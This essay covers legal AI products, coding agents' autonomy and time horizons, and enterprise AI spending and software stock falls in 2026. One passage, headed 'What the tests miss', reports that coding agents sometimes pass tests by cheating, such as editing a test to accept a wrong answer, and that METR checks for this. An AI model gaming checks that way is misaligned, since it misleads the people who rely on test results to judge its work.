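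*OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) describes an earlier version of the model at the top of the table. The newer version's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that adapting a general model to law still helps. But both tests measure models, so they don't show how finished products such as Harvey, Legora or CoCounsel would perform. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a review of CoCounsel on 50 complex tasks, which Thomson Reuters had experienced lawyers carry out. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, so buyers would still benefit from an outside test.

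### What a specialist adds

Many law firms and legal departments pay for specialist products. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Harvey had more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and over 3,000 customers in September 2026. That is roughly $130,000 a year per customer. For a customer with 100 lawyers, it would be about $1,300 per lawyer, or a little over three hours of billing at $400 an hour. The annual recurring revenue of Legora, a Swedish competitor, reached an estimated $100 million in April 2026. *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* (Asplund) reports that law firms are buying both products and moving licenses between lawyers as projects change.

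Legora built its product on other companies' leading models, so its customers are paying for more than the model. Contrary Research describes the product as a workspace that combines legal research, contract review and drafting. Specialist vendors can also connect the model to a firm's past contracts and playbooks, and keep one client's documents away from lawyers who work for another. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database that shows whether later decisions have overturned a case. A base model can't reliably provide this information from training alone because courts issue new decisions every day.

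Legal research tools can still hallucinate when they retrieve documents from a database before answering. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools of this kind. Those tools are now old, but the problem remains because a model can find the right case and still misdescribe it.

Suppliers of general-purpose assistants are copying some of these features. Anthropic's move into law in early 2026 coincided with a fall in legal publishers' shares, and the company released a larger legal package in May. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft followed between August and October. Microsoft's version works in Word, where it compares contracts with playbooks and writes drafts based on a firm's approved documents. The law firm Clyde & Co is giving every employee a premium license for Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant. Ambrogi also reports that Harvey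 and Legora are among Microsoft's partners, so lawyers can use a specialist tool from inside the general product.

Thomson Reuters has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. CoCounsel runs on Claude, which can also call CoCounsel as a tool, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Hires Ironclad Co-Founder Jason Boehmig as Tech Giant Moves Into Legaltech*. Small firms have cheaper options. Descrybe (2026), which offers case-law research on its own site and inside ChatGPT, charges $50 a month for its full platform. A firm that mainly needs case research could buy that and a general assistant for much less than Harvey's average customer pays, but it would have to set up its own playbooks and controls.

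### Who gains when a review takes less time

A law firm that bills by the hour earns less when its lawyers work faster. The table uses illustrative prices and the earlier software contract, which takes 120 minutes by hand and 75 minutes with an agent and a full reading.

| Arrangement | By hand | With the agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bills $400 an hour | Client pays $800 | Client pays $500 | Client saves $300 |
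| Firm charges a fixed $800 | Firm works 120 minutes | Firm works 75 minutes | Firm saves 45 minutes |
| In-house lawyer costs $120 an hour | Company spends $240 | Company spends $150 | Company saves $90 |
| Company moves the review in-house | Company pays a firm $800 | Company spends $150 | Company saves $650 |

The hourly firm loses $300 unless its lawyers can fill the freed time with other billable work. A firm with too little work would have to raise its rate to $640 an hour to earn the same $800, and clients might refuse to pay that. The last row exaggerates the agent's effect, because most of the $650 comes from using a cheaper lawyer. But an in-house department may have time for the review only because the agent shortens it.

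Hourly billing also affects how much checking a firm wants to do. A firm that bills by the hour earns $300 from the 45-minute full reading, so it has no financial reason to skip it. For an in-house department or a firm that charges a fixed fee, the same reading is a cost, so they have more reason to buy an agent that needs less checking and to skip the reading when a contract is routine.

Professional rules limit how much of the saving a firm can keep. Under the ABA's opinion, lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for time they actually spend, and even a flat fee may become unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. Clients also seem to be pressing for change. Pasternak (2026), in *New Research*, reports on a survey of 300 in-house legal professionals. They saw savings from AI both in their own departments and from outside firms, and were preparing a new approach to billing. The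 survey comes from Everlaw, which sells legal software and has a commercial interest in its adoption.

### Legal help without a lawyer

US states restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers. Definitions vary, but an unlicensed company can generally sell legal information and blank forms, and can't advise customers on how the law applies to their situation. Software that fills in a form from a customer's answers falls between the two. In 1999, Texas exempted legal software from its restrictions if the product carries a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

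Regulators can also penalize an AI supplier for overstating what it sells. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", but the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the commission finalized an order that required the company to pay $193,000 and barred it from making such claims without evidence.

People can still ask a general assistant for legal help, and usually no lawyer reviews the answer. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on the civil legal problems of ordinary people. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports that the models were better at explaining the law than at referring people to local services, and that they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for referrals. Someone facing eviction may need the address of a legal aid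 office more than an explanation of the statute.

In 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority went further and licensed Garfield AI, an AI-based law firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The client has to approve each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors remain accountable for its work. A solicitor doesn't have to approve every letter, so the firm can review only a sample once its checks show that the system is reliable. Garfield can work this way partly because its tasks are narrow and repetitive.

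Companies have even more freedom with their own contracts, because American rules on unauthorized practice of law mainly restrict legal services for others. A purchasing manager can generally agree to a routine contract without asking the legal department, and can use an agent to review it first. The company can set a maximum contract value, as the shop does for refunds, and send anything larger to a lawyer.

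## Why did coding agents gain autonomy and longer tasks first?

Programmers can often find out whether an agent's code works by running it, which takes seconds and costs almost nothing, whereas a lawyer who wants to know whether an agent missed a clause has to read the contract. Programmers can also undo most mistakes in code, and the people who use coding agents can usually judge the results themselves.

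### One change to a shop's software

Suppose a shop wants its refund system to reject a second refund on the same order. A programmer gives the job to a coding agent, which reads the existing code and adds the rule. The agent also writes tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the result. One test refunds a lamp and passes if the refund goes through. Another requests the same refund again and passes if the system rejects it. The agent runs both, and also runs the shop's 2,000 existing tests to check whether the change broke anything else. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the code and tries again without involving the programmer.

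Tests save human time by rejecting bad attempts before anyone reads them. Suppose an agent gets a change right on 60% of attempts, and a programmer needs 15 minutes to review each one. Without tests, the programmer reads an average of 1.67 attempts for each correct one, which takes 25 minutes. If tests reject four out of five faulty attempts, the programmer reads only 1.13, which takes 17 minutes. A programmer who trusted the tests and read nothing would spend no time reviewing, but about 12% of the accepted changes would be wrong. Long chains of steps are most useful when checking the result takes no more human effort than it would after a short task, and running tests meets that condition.

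Version control makes the remaining errors easier to undo. Programmers use software such as Git to keep every saved version of their code. The agent works on a separate copy and submits a pull request, which is a request to add its change to the main version and shows each changed line. If a fault appears later, a programmer can restore the previous version in minutes. Restoring the code doesn't undo the effects of the fault. If the new rule wrongly refuses 500 customers over a weekend, some of them will shop elsewhere even after the programmer removes it.

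Buyers of coding agents can also tell how well the agents work. A programmer who gives two agents the same bug can soon see which one fixed it, whereas Jake Moffatt had no easy way to tell that Air Canada's chatbot was wrong about bereavement fares. A good coding agent can therefore win customers quickly, and its users learn which tasks they can safely leave to it.

The same tests help developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to this method, which is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Easy checking therefore improved coding agents and made buyers more willing to let them work unsupervised.

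### What the tests miss

The refund change could pass every test and still cause trouble. The agent may have copied the rule into three files, so a programmer who updates it next year could miss one. It may have let any customer see someone else's order by editing the order number in the web address, a security fault that nobody wrote a test for. The rule itself may be badly designed, because a customer who bought two lamps and broke them on different days has a good reason to ask for a second refund. If the agent misunderstood the request, the tests it wrote probably contain the same misunderstanding.

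Agents can also pass tests by cheating, for example by editing a test to accept the wrong answer. METR checks its test runs for such cheating, automatically and by hand. It has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. A company that counts passing tests will therefore overestimate how much of the code it can use.

Someone still has to check the code for these faults, and agents have given reviewers more to read. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared early adopters of AI tools with companies that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted agents, programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of requested changes that reached users didn't increase significantly, and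 the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The changes didn't become larger on average either.

Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. If a team submits 23% more changes and each one takes, say, 10% longer to review, its weekly reviewing time rises from 40 hours to 54. Demirer, who also worked on the chaining model, and two other economists found a similar pattern. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. App stores received more releases without a matching increase in downloads or user reviews, so some of the extra software may have had few users.

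Palazzolo reports in *The Unintended Consequences of Codex’s Comeback* that OpenAI employees made so many changes with Codex that they caused outages in internal systems. A company in this position gains little from a faster coding agent. It gains more by reviewing fewer changes, for example by letting routine ones through once they pass the tests. The review burden slows the adoption of agents, but it also gives companies a reason to make them more autonomous.

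### Do programmers finish sooner?

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saved time for 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

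| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither later result clearly differs from zero, and both probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If three tasks in ten were like that, and all ten took equally long by hand, AI would save about 30% of the time overall, even if the experiment measured only a 4% saving on the other seven. METR also cut the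 pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away.

Agents made working time harder to measure, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding up developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but they consider their data very weak evidence of the size of the change. The developers' refusal to work without AI is good evidence of demand, but not of productivity, since the first group also believed that AI was helping.

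### How long a task can an agent finish?

To measure time horizons, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve across all the tasks that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

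| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | About 6 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | About 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | About 14 |

METR later corrected an error in its method. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a revised 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly every task in the test. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its standard tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and reported that capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

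A 50% horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer who learns which tasks the model handles reliably can get far better results than the average.

Which horizon matters to a buyer depends on how much harm a failure does. If good tests expose a failed attempt, the programmer loses only some computing and a little time, so an agent that succeeds half the time can be worth using. A shop whose agent answers customers directly needs a success rate much higher than 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Horizons at high success rates are much shorter, so the same model can do a day's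 work for a programmer but only a few minutes' work in a job where its work is hard to check.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the horizon by the same amount isn't always equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

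### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike many tasks at work. The people who set the times were also new to each task, so they probably took longer than an employee who already knew the project. The success rates here are OpenAI's estimates of how often coding agents finish the company's own research tasks without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The horizons are rough estimates calculated from those rates with the same kind of curve METR uses.

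| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, but the 80% horizon barely changed. The second result is less certain because it assumes that the curve holds for tasks much shorter than two hours. Naam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates from benchmark scores that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That puts the internal figure at about 12 minutes.

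Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly misleading. His comparison does show that a company can't use test results to predict how long an agent will work reliably on the company's projects. But some real tasks may be impossible or too vague for anyone to finish, which would lower an agent's success rate without revealing much about its ability. Success rates also vary widely within software. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for users.

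### How much freedom programmers give

Anthropic found in a February 2026 study that the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length over three months, while the typical turn stayed under a minute. Only one turn in a thousand lasts that long, so the growth reflects the most ambitious uses. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

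Experienced Claude Code users let it run without manual approval about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted it more. Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so part of the difference in approvals may just be people switching off a setting they find tedious. But interventions by Anthropic's own employees also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

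The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions, and it does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). People most often interrupt to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions). A supplier could lengthen turns by training the agent to ask less, but when the agent chose the wrong approach, users would take longer to find out.

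Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made across industries by agents its customers had built. A tool call is one action, such as running a program or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many.

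The study covers one supplier's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. But a person may have checked the finished work in another program, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Counting calls also exaggerates software's share of the work. If a coding task takes 40 calls and every other task takes four, software could account for half of all calls but only one task in eleven.

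Newer data suggest that people have delegated longer tasks since then. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's competing product, through June 2026. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since January. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures count requests, so they don't show how many of the long tasks succeeded.

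OpenAI's researchers now run agents throughout the day, often several at a time. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. That is far more than a researcher's daily pay, so OpenAI must be using agents this heavily to get more research done, not to save on wages.

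### Is coding narrow?

An agent that writes and runs code can do many kinds of work besides software engineering. It can rename 10,000 files, find duplicate payments in a year of invoices or turn survey answers into charts. It can write a new program for each job, so its maker doesn't have to build a separate tool for each. This is why Staufer and colleagues classed Claude Code as general-purpose, and why suppliers can sell much the same agents for office work.

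Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how people use that ability. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session and classified its main purpose.

| Purpose | Share of all sessions | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new code | 25% | Not given | Not given |
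| Fixing code | 26% | 33% | 19% |
| Testing code or directing other agents | 5% | Not given | Not given |
| Running and configuring software | 17% | 14% | 21% |
| Planning or studying existing systems | 14% | Not given | Not given |
| Analyzing data or writing documents | 13% | About 10% | About 20% |

By April, one session in five was for data analysis or documents, which an office worker might not think of as programming. In the roughly 70% of sessions where Anthropic could infer the user's occupation, people in software-related jobs were the largest group, followed by those in business and finance. Outside software, use grew fastest among managers, salespeople and legal workers.

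Users without a software job did nearly as well as programmers. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, programmers had verified success in 34% and everyone else in 29%. Knowing the subject mattered more, with novices at the task succeeding in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. An accountant who has never programmed can be an expert in this sense if they can state exactly which rules a program for checking the books must follow.

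Expertise also affected how much people could delegate. The agent typically took 12 actions per instruction from an expert and five per instruction from a novice. In the average session, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A coding agent can therefore replace much of the programming skill a job requires without replacing knowledge of the job.

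These results leave out sessions that ran without a user present, which are a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and probably the most autonomous. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the work afterward. Its standard for success suits code better than other work, such as memos, which has no tests to pass.

That difference limits how far coding agents can take their autonomy into other fields. An agent can do legal work by programming, for example by writing a program that finds contracts without a liability cap. Tests can confirm that the program opens every file and finds the usual wording, but it could still miss an unusually worded cap. A lawyer would have to spend time reading contracts to check.

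Newsroom America reports a similar limit in METR's November 2026 tests, which included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Programming ability lets an agent attempt many kinds of work, but these results suggest that the quality of the work can vary widely.

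Data from OpenAI also show coding agents spreading beyond programmers. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers. OpenAI reports that more than a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding, so most of it was other work. But The Next Web notes that only about 17% of organizations and under 1% of individuals used Codex, and that nobody outside OpenAI had verified the usage figures.

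OpenAI's own staff are the heaviest and least typical users. In June 2026, the median employee in a legal role there generated 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025. That count includes all output from Codex and ChatGPT, even drafts that nobody kept.

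## Are general agents displacing narrow products?

Heavy use of Codex inside OpenAI is weak evidence of what other companies buy. In 2025, companies that built agents mostly gave them narrow jobs with fixed steps. Since then, the leading AI labs have used general agents to enter law, finance and other specialist markets.

### What companies had deployed in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Sixteen of the 20 teams had built agents that follow a structured workflow. One of these agents helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely,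 and it did so in an isolated environment with automatic checks.

| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Agent takes fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| Team uses models without further training | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Builder cites fewer human task-hours as a reason for the agent | 72% | 66 survey answers |
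| Agent mainly serves the company's own employees | 52% | 67 survey answers |

These were narrow products built on general models. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from leading developers, and they considered the running costs negligible compared with the wages of experts such as doctors and senior engineers.

The sample is small and not random. The researchers started with their own professional contacts, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. Even with a random sample of 60, the true figure behind the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%. The researchers advise against treating their results as estimates of how common each practice is. They surveyed only builders, which excludes companies that just bought ChatGPT subscriptions, so the study probably overstates the narrow share of business use.

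Companies may have limited their agents because they wanted control or because the models weren't good enough. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give the second explanation in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*. They tested models from late 2025 on support tasks at a simulated computer-parts shop, and the best one failed about 40% of them. But the teams studied in *Measuring Agents in Production* restricted autonomy on purpose, and the paper suggests that human oversight could remain a deliberate design choice.

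Models have improved a great deal since then, so newer surveys offer a partial test. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises. Only 2% described more than three-quarters of their AI systems as advanced and largely autonomous. More than 80% said half or fewer of their systems really coordinated multi-step work. The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't use them to measure how much autonomy grew, but better models clearly hadn't removed the limits by August 2026.

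### Where the money went in 2026

The most detailed estimates of business spending come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Menlo, a venture capital firm, has invested in Anthropic and other companies it covers, so it benefits if people believe the market is large. It estimates that by September 2026 companies were spending $176.8 billion a year on deploying AI, up from $33 billion in 2025. Applications, which are finished products such as coding agents, accounted for $77.3 billion of this.

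The table combines figures from 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026) and SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), two accounts of the same study.

| Application | Annual spending, 2026 | Multiple of 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0 billion | 7.7 |
| Chatbots and productivity assistants | $25.0 billion | 3 |
| Customer success, including support | $2.7 billion | 4.3 |
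| IT departments | $1.6 billion | 2.3 |
| Sales | $1.4 billion | 3.6 |
| Marketing | $1.2 billion | 1.8 |
| Human resources | $0.9 billion | 2.5 |
| All applications | $77.3 billion | About 4 |

Spending on support agents grew faster than spending on general assistants, although from a much smaller base. We would expect the opposite if assistants were replacing support agents. Spending on products for sales teams also grew faster than spending on assistants, while products for IT, marketing and human resources fell behind.

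In coding, the laboratories accounted for most of the growth in sales. Annual sales of their coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion, while those of all other suppliers grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. The other suppliers' share fell from about 78% to 29%. It's hard to say how much of this was displacement, because some customers who chose Claude Code would otherwise have bought Cursor and others would have bought nothing.

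The coding category also includes some general office work. About a fifth of Claude Code sessions in April 2026 were for data analysis or documents. If a fifth of the laboratories' $24 billion paid for such work, that would be $4.8 billion, more than companies spent on customer success products.

Menlo Ventures also estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of all deployment spending, or $122.7 billion, up from 50% a year earlier. This is not the market share of general products. Other suppliers sold at least $23.2 billion of applications in coding, assistants and healthcare, so the three laboratories can have sold at most $54.1 billion of applications. The remaining $68.6 billion or more must have come from other sources, presumably mostly companies that pay to use the laboratories' models in other software. Many narrow agents depend on such models, and few developers modify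 them. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that in the same study the share of AI developers who train models further rose only from 6% to 10%.

*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) lists estimates of the whole market for 2025 that range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion, mostly because they count different things. Shares and growth rates are therefore more useful than totals.

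Ramp, a business payments company, provides an independent check because it can see what its customers pay AI suppliers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Customer support teams accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. A rise that fast could come from a few large customers, and the department that pays for a product isn't always the one that uses it. *Where enterprises are actually adopting AI*, from a16z, another AI investor, also puts coding far ahead of support and search.

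A few heavy users account for most of these totals. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers. Companies in that top 1% typically spend $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company spends $16.32. The median is too low to cover a $20 subscription for every employee, so the typical company is unlikely to have replaced much software with general agents.

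### From coding agents to office agents

In January 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, which gives office workers the kind of agent that Claude Code gives programmers. About two weeks later, on January 30, it released 11 open-source plugins for Cowork, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. Each plugin contains instructions and connections that prepare the agent for one kind of work. The legal plugin covered contract review, compliance and the sorting of confidentiality agreements. *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* lists others for finance, sales, marketing, support and biology research, and one that creates new plugins.

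A plugin adapts a general agent to a specific job, much as a specialist supplier adapts a general model. Some suppliers had spent years building such adaptations, and Anthropic was giving a version of them away. A company reviewing a software contract could now give Cowork its playbook and ask for a redline without buying a contract-review product. It would still need a lawyer to check the result, and it wouldn't get a legal database. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* accordingly describes a greater threat to Thomson Reuters' tools for automating legal work than to its database.

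Software shares were already falling, and on February 3 they fell much further. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reports that some investors blamed the plugins. RELX, which owns the legal research company LexisNexis, lost 14%, and the financial data company FactSet lost 10.5%. Companies in one software index lost more than $285 billion of market value. On February 20 Anthropic announced a tool that finds and fixes security flaws, and shares in security software companies fell too.

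The affected companies' later financial results are better evidence of what customers did. The table takes these results from Thomson Reuters (2026), StockStory's *LegalZoom’s (NASDAQ:LZ) Q2 CY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) and Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026).

| Company | Fall in share price, early February | Later revenue growth, year on year | Outlook |
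|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Nearly 18% | 10% in July to September; 9% in its legal business | About 9.5% for the full year |
| LegalZoom | 19.7% | 6.6% in April to June | Cut its full-year revenue forecast from $820 million to $800 million |
| Salesforce | Between 7% and 11% | 13% in August to October, or about 8% without a company it had acquired | 8% to 10% in the next quarter |

Revenue at all three companies kept growing while their share prices swung. In August, *AI Isn't Eating SaaS* (Sirois, 2026) described a sharp recovery after strong results from Salesforce and ServiceNow, which makes software for IT departments. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) dismissed the earlier fall as a "misguided panic". Then in October ServiceNow reported revenue growth of 20.5%, but its shares fell more than 24% because investors were worried that it expected its contracted revenue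 to grow more slowly (钛媒体, *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*). Salesforce's shares dropped in December for a similar reason (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

A share price can fall sharply without any customers leaving because it depends on the profits investors expect many years ahead. Suppose investors want a 9% annual return and expect a company's profits to grow 5% a year forever. They would pay 25 times next year's profit. If they cut their growth forecast to 4%, they would pay 20 times, which is 20% less. SaaStr cites an estimate that AI reduced the growth of subscription software from about 13% to 11% in 2026. A large fall in share prices could be reasonable if investors expect that slowdown to last.

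A loss of customers can also take a long time to show up in revenue. If a supplier's contracts run for three years, about a third come up for renewal each year. If 10% of the customers up for renewal left for a general agent, revenue would fall by only 3.3% in the first year, and price increases could hide the loss. The results so far rule out a sudden collapse, but a slow decline could still be under way.

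### Consumers and businesses

LegalZoom, which sells legal services to individuals and small businesses, did worst of the three. It had 1.89 million subscribers in the second quarter, 63,000 fewer than a year earlier, and it cut 13% of its staff. Its managers mainly blamed Google, according to *LegalZoom二季度利润率大幅提升搜索流量下滑是主因* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. After Google began answering questions with AI, fewer people reached LegalZoom through search, and each new customer cost more to find. Walen (2026) reports in *LegalZoom.com (NASDAQ:LZ) Issues Earnings Results, Meets Estimates* that third-quarter revenue was $195.15 million, slightly above the company's reduced forecast.

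Google's AI answers hurt LegalZoom even though they don't do most of its work, such as registering companies and filing trademarks. They can do the same to any narrow product that relies on search to find new customers, even if no general agent can match it. Thomson Reuters is less exposed because a law firm that already subscribes to Westlaw doesn't need Google to find it.

Consumers also have better reasons than businesses to choose a general product. A household has many small jobs that seldom repeat. Suppose it could use AI for ten kinds of work, each worth $4 a month. It would gladly pay $20 a month for a general assistant that did all ten, but it wouldn't pay $10 for a product that did only one. A retailer with 10 million support conversations a year has enough of one kind of work to justify a specialized product.

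Most consumers still use AI mainly to get answers and drafts. Menlo Ventures reports that four in ten AI users have tried an agent, but many may have done so only once. Codex was far more common among organizations than among individuals in the first half of 2026. Because it began as a tool for programmers, that gap understates consumers' interest in agents for shopping or travel.

Token counts make agents look more common than they are, because an agent may read dozens of files for one job. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, agents account for 80% of all tokens, about seven times as many as people use directly. If an agent's job took 100 times as many tokens as a person's question, OpenRouter would handle only about seven agent jobs for every 100 questions.

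Success with consumers may still help a general agent spread to businesses. Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI could follow Anthropic's path, first with a strong coding agent and then with a popular consumer agent that gets companies' attention. In October, 6.3% of the businesses on Ramp paid SpaceXAI, up from 4.1% a month earlier.

### Replacing products or coordinating them

A general agent can replace a narrow product, but it can also use one on the customer's behalf. On February 24, three weeks after the fall in software shares, Anthropic announced partnerships with Harvey, LegalZoom and the legal software company Intapp. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) reports that the partnerships connect the companies' legal resources to Claude. LegalZoom has also put its services inside ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Someone who asks one of these assistants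 how to start a business can then buy the paperwork from LegalZoom.

Outside coding, the evidence suggests that companies are coordinating narrow products more than replacing them. SaaStr cites a finding that companies have rarely used AI to replace the systems that hold their official records of customers, staff and finances. In a survey described by Plumb, 85% of companies used at least two tools to build and coordinate agents, and 53% expected to manage their agents through a mix of suppliers' and other systems by the end of 2026.

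Companies often buy more than one general product too. Among businesses on Ramp, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI in October. So at least 28.6% paid both companies, which is half of the businesses that bought AI. Some may be comparing the two before choosing one, but for now many buyers don't treat even two general suppliers as interchangeable.

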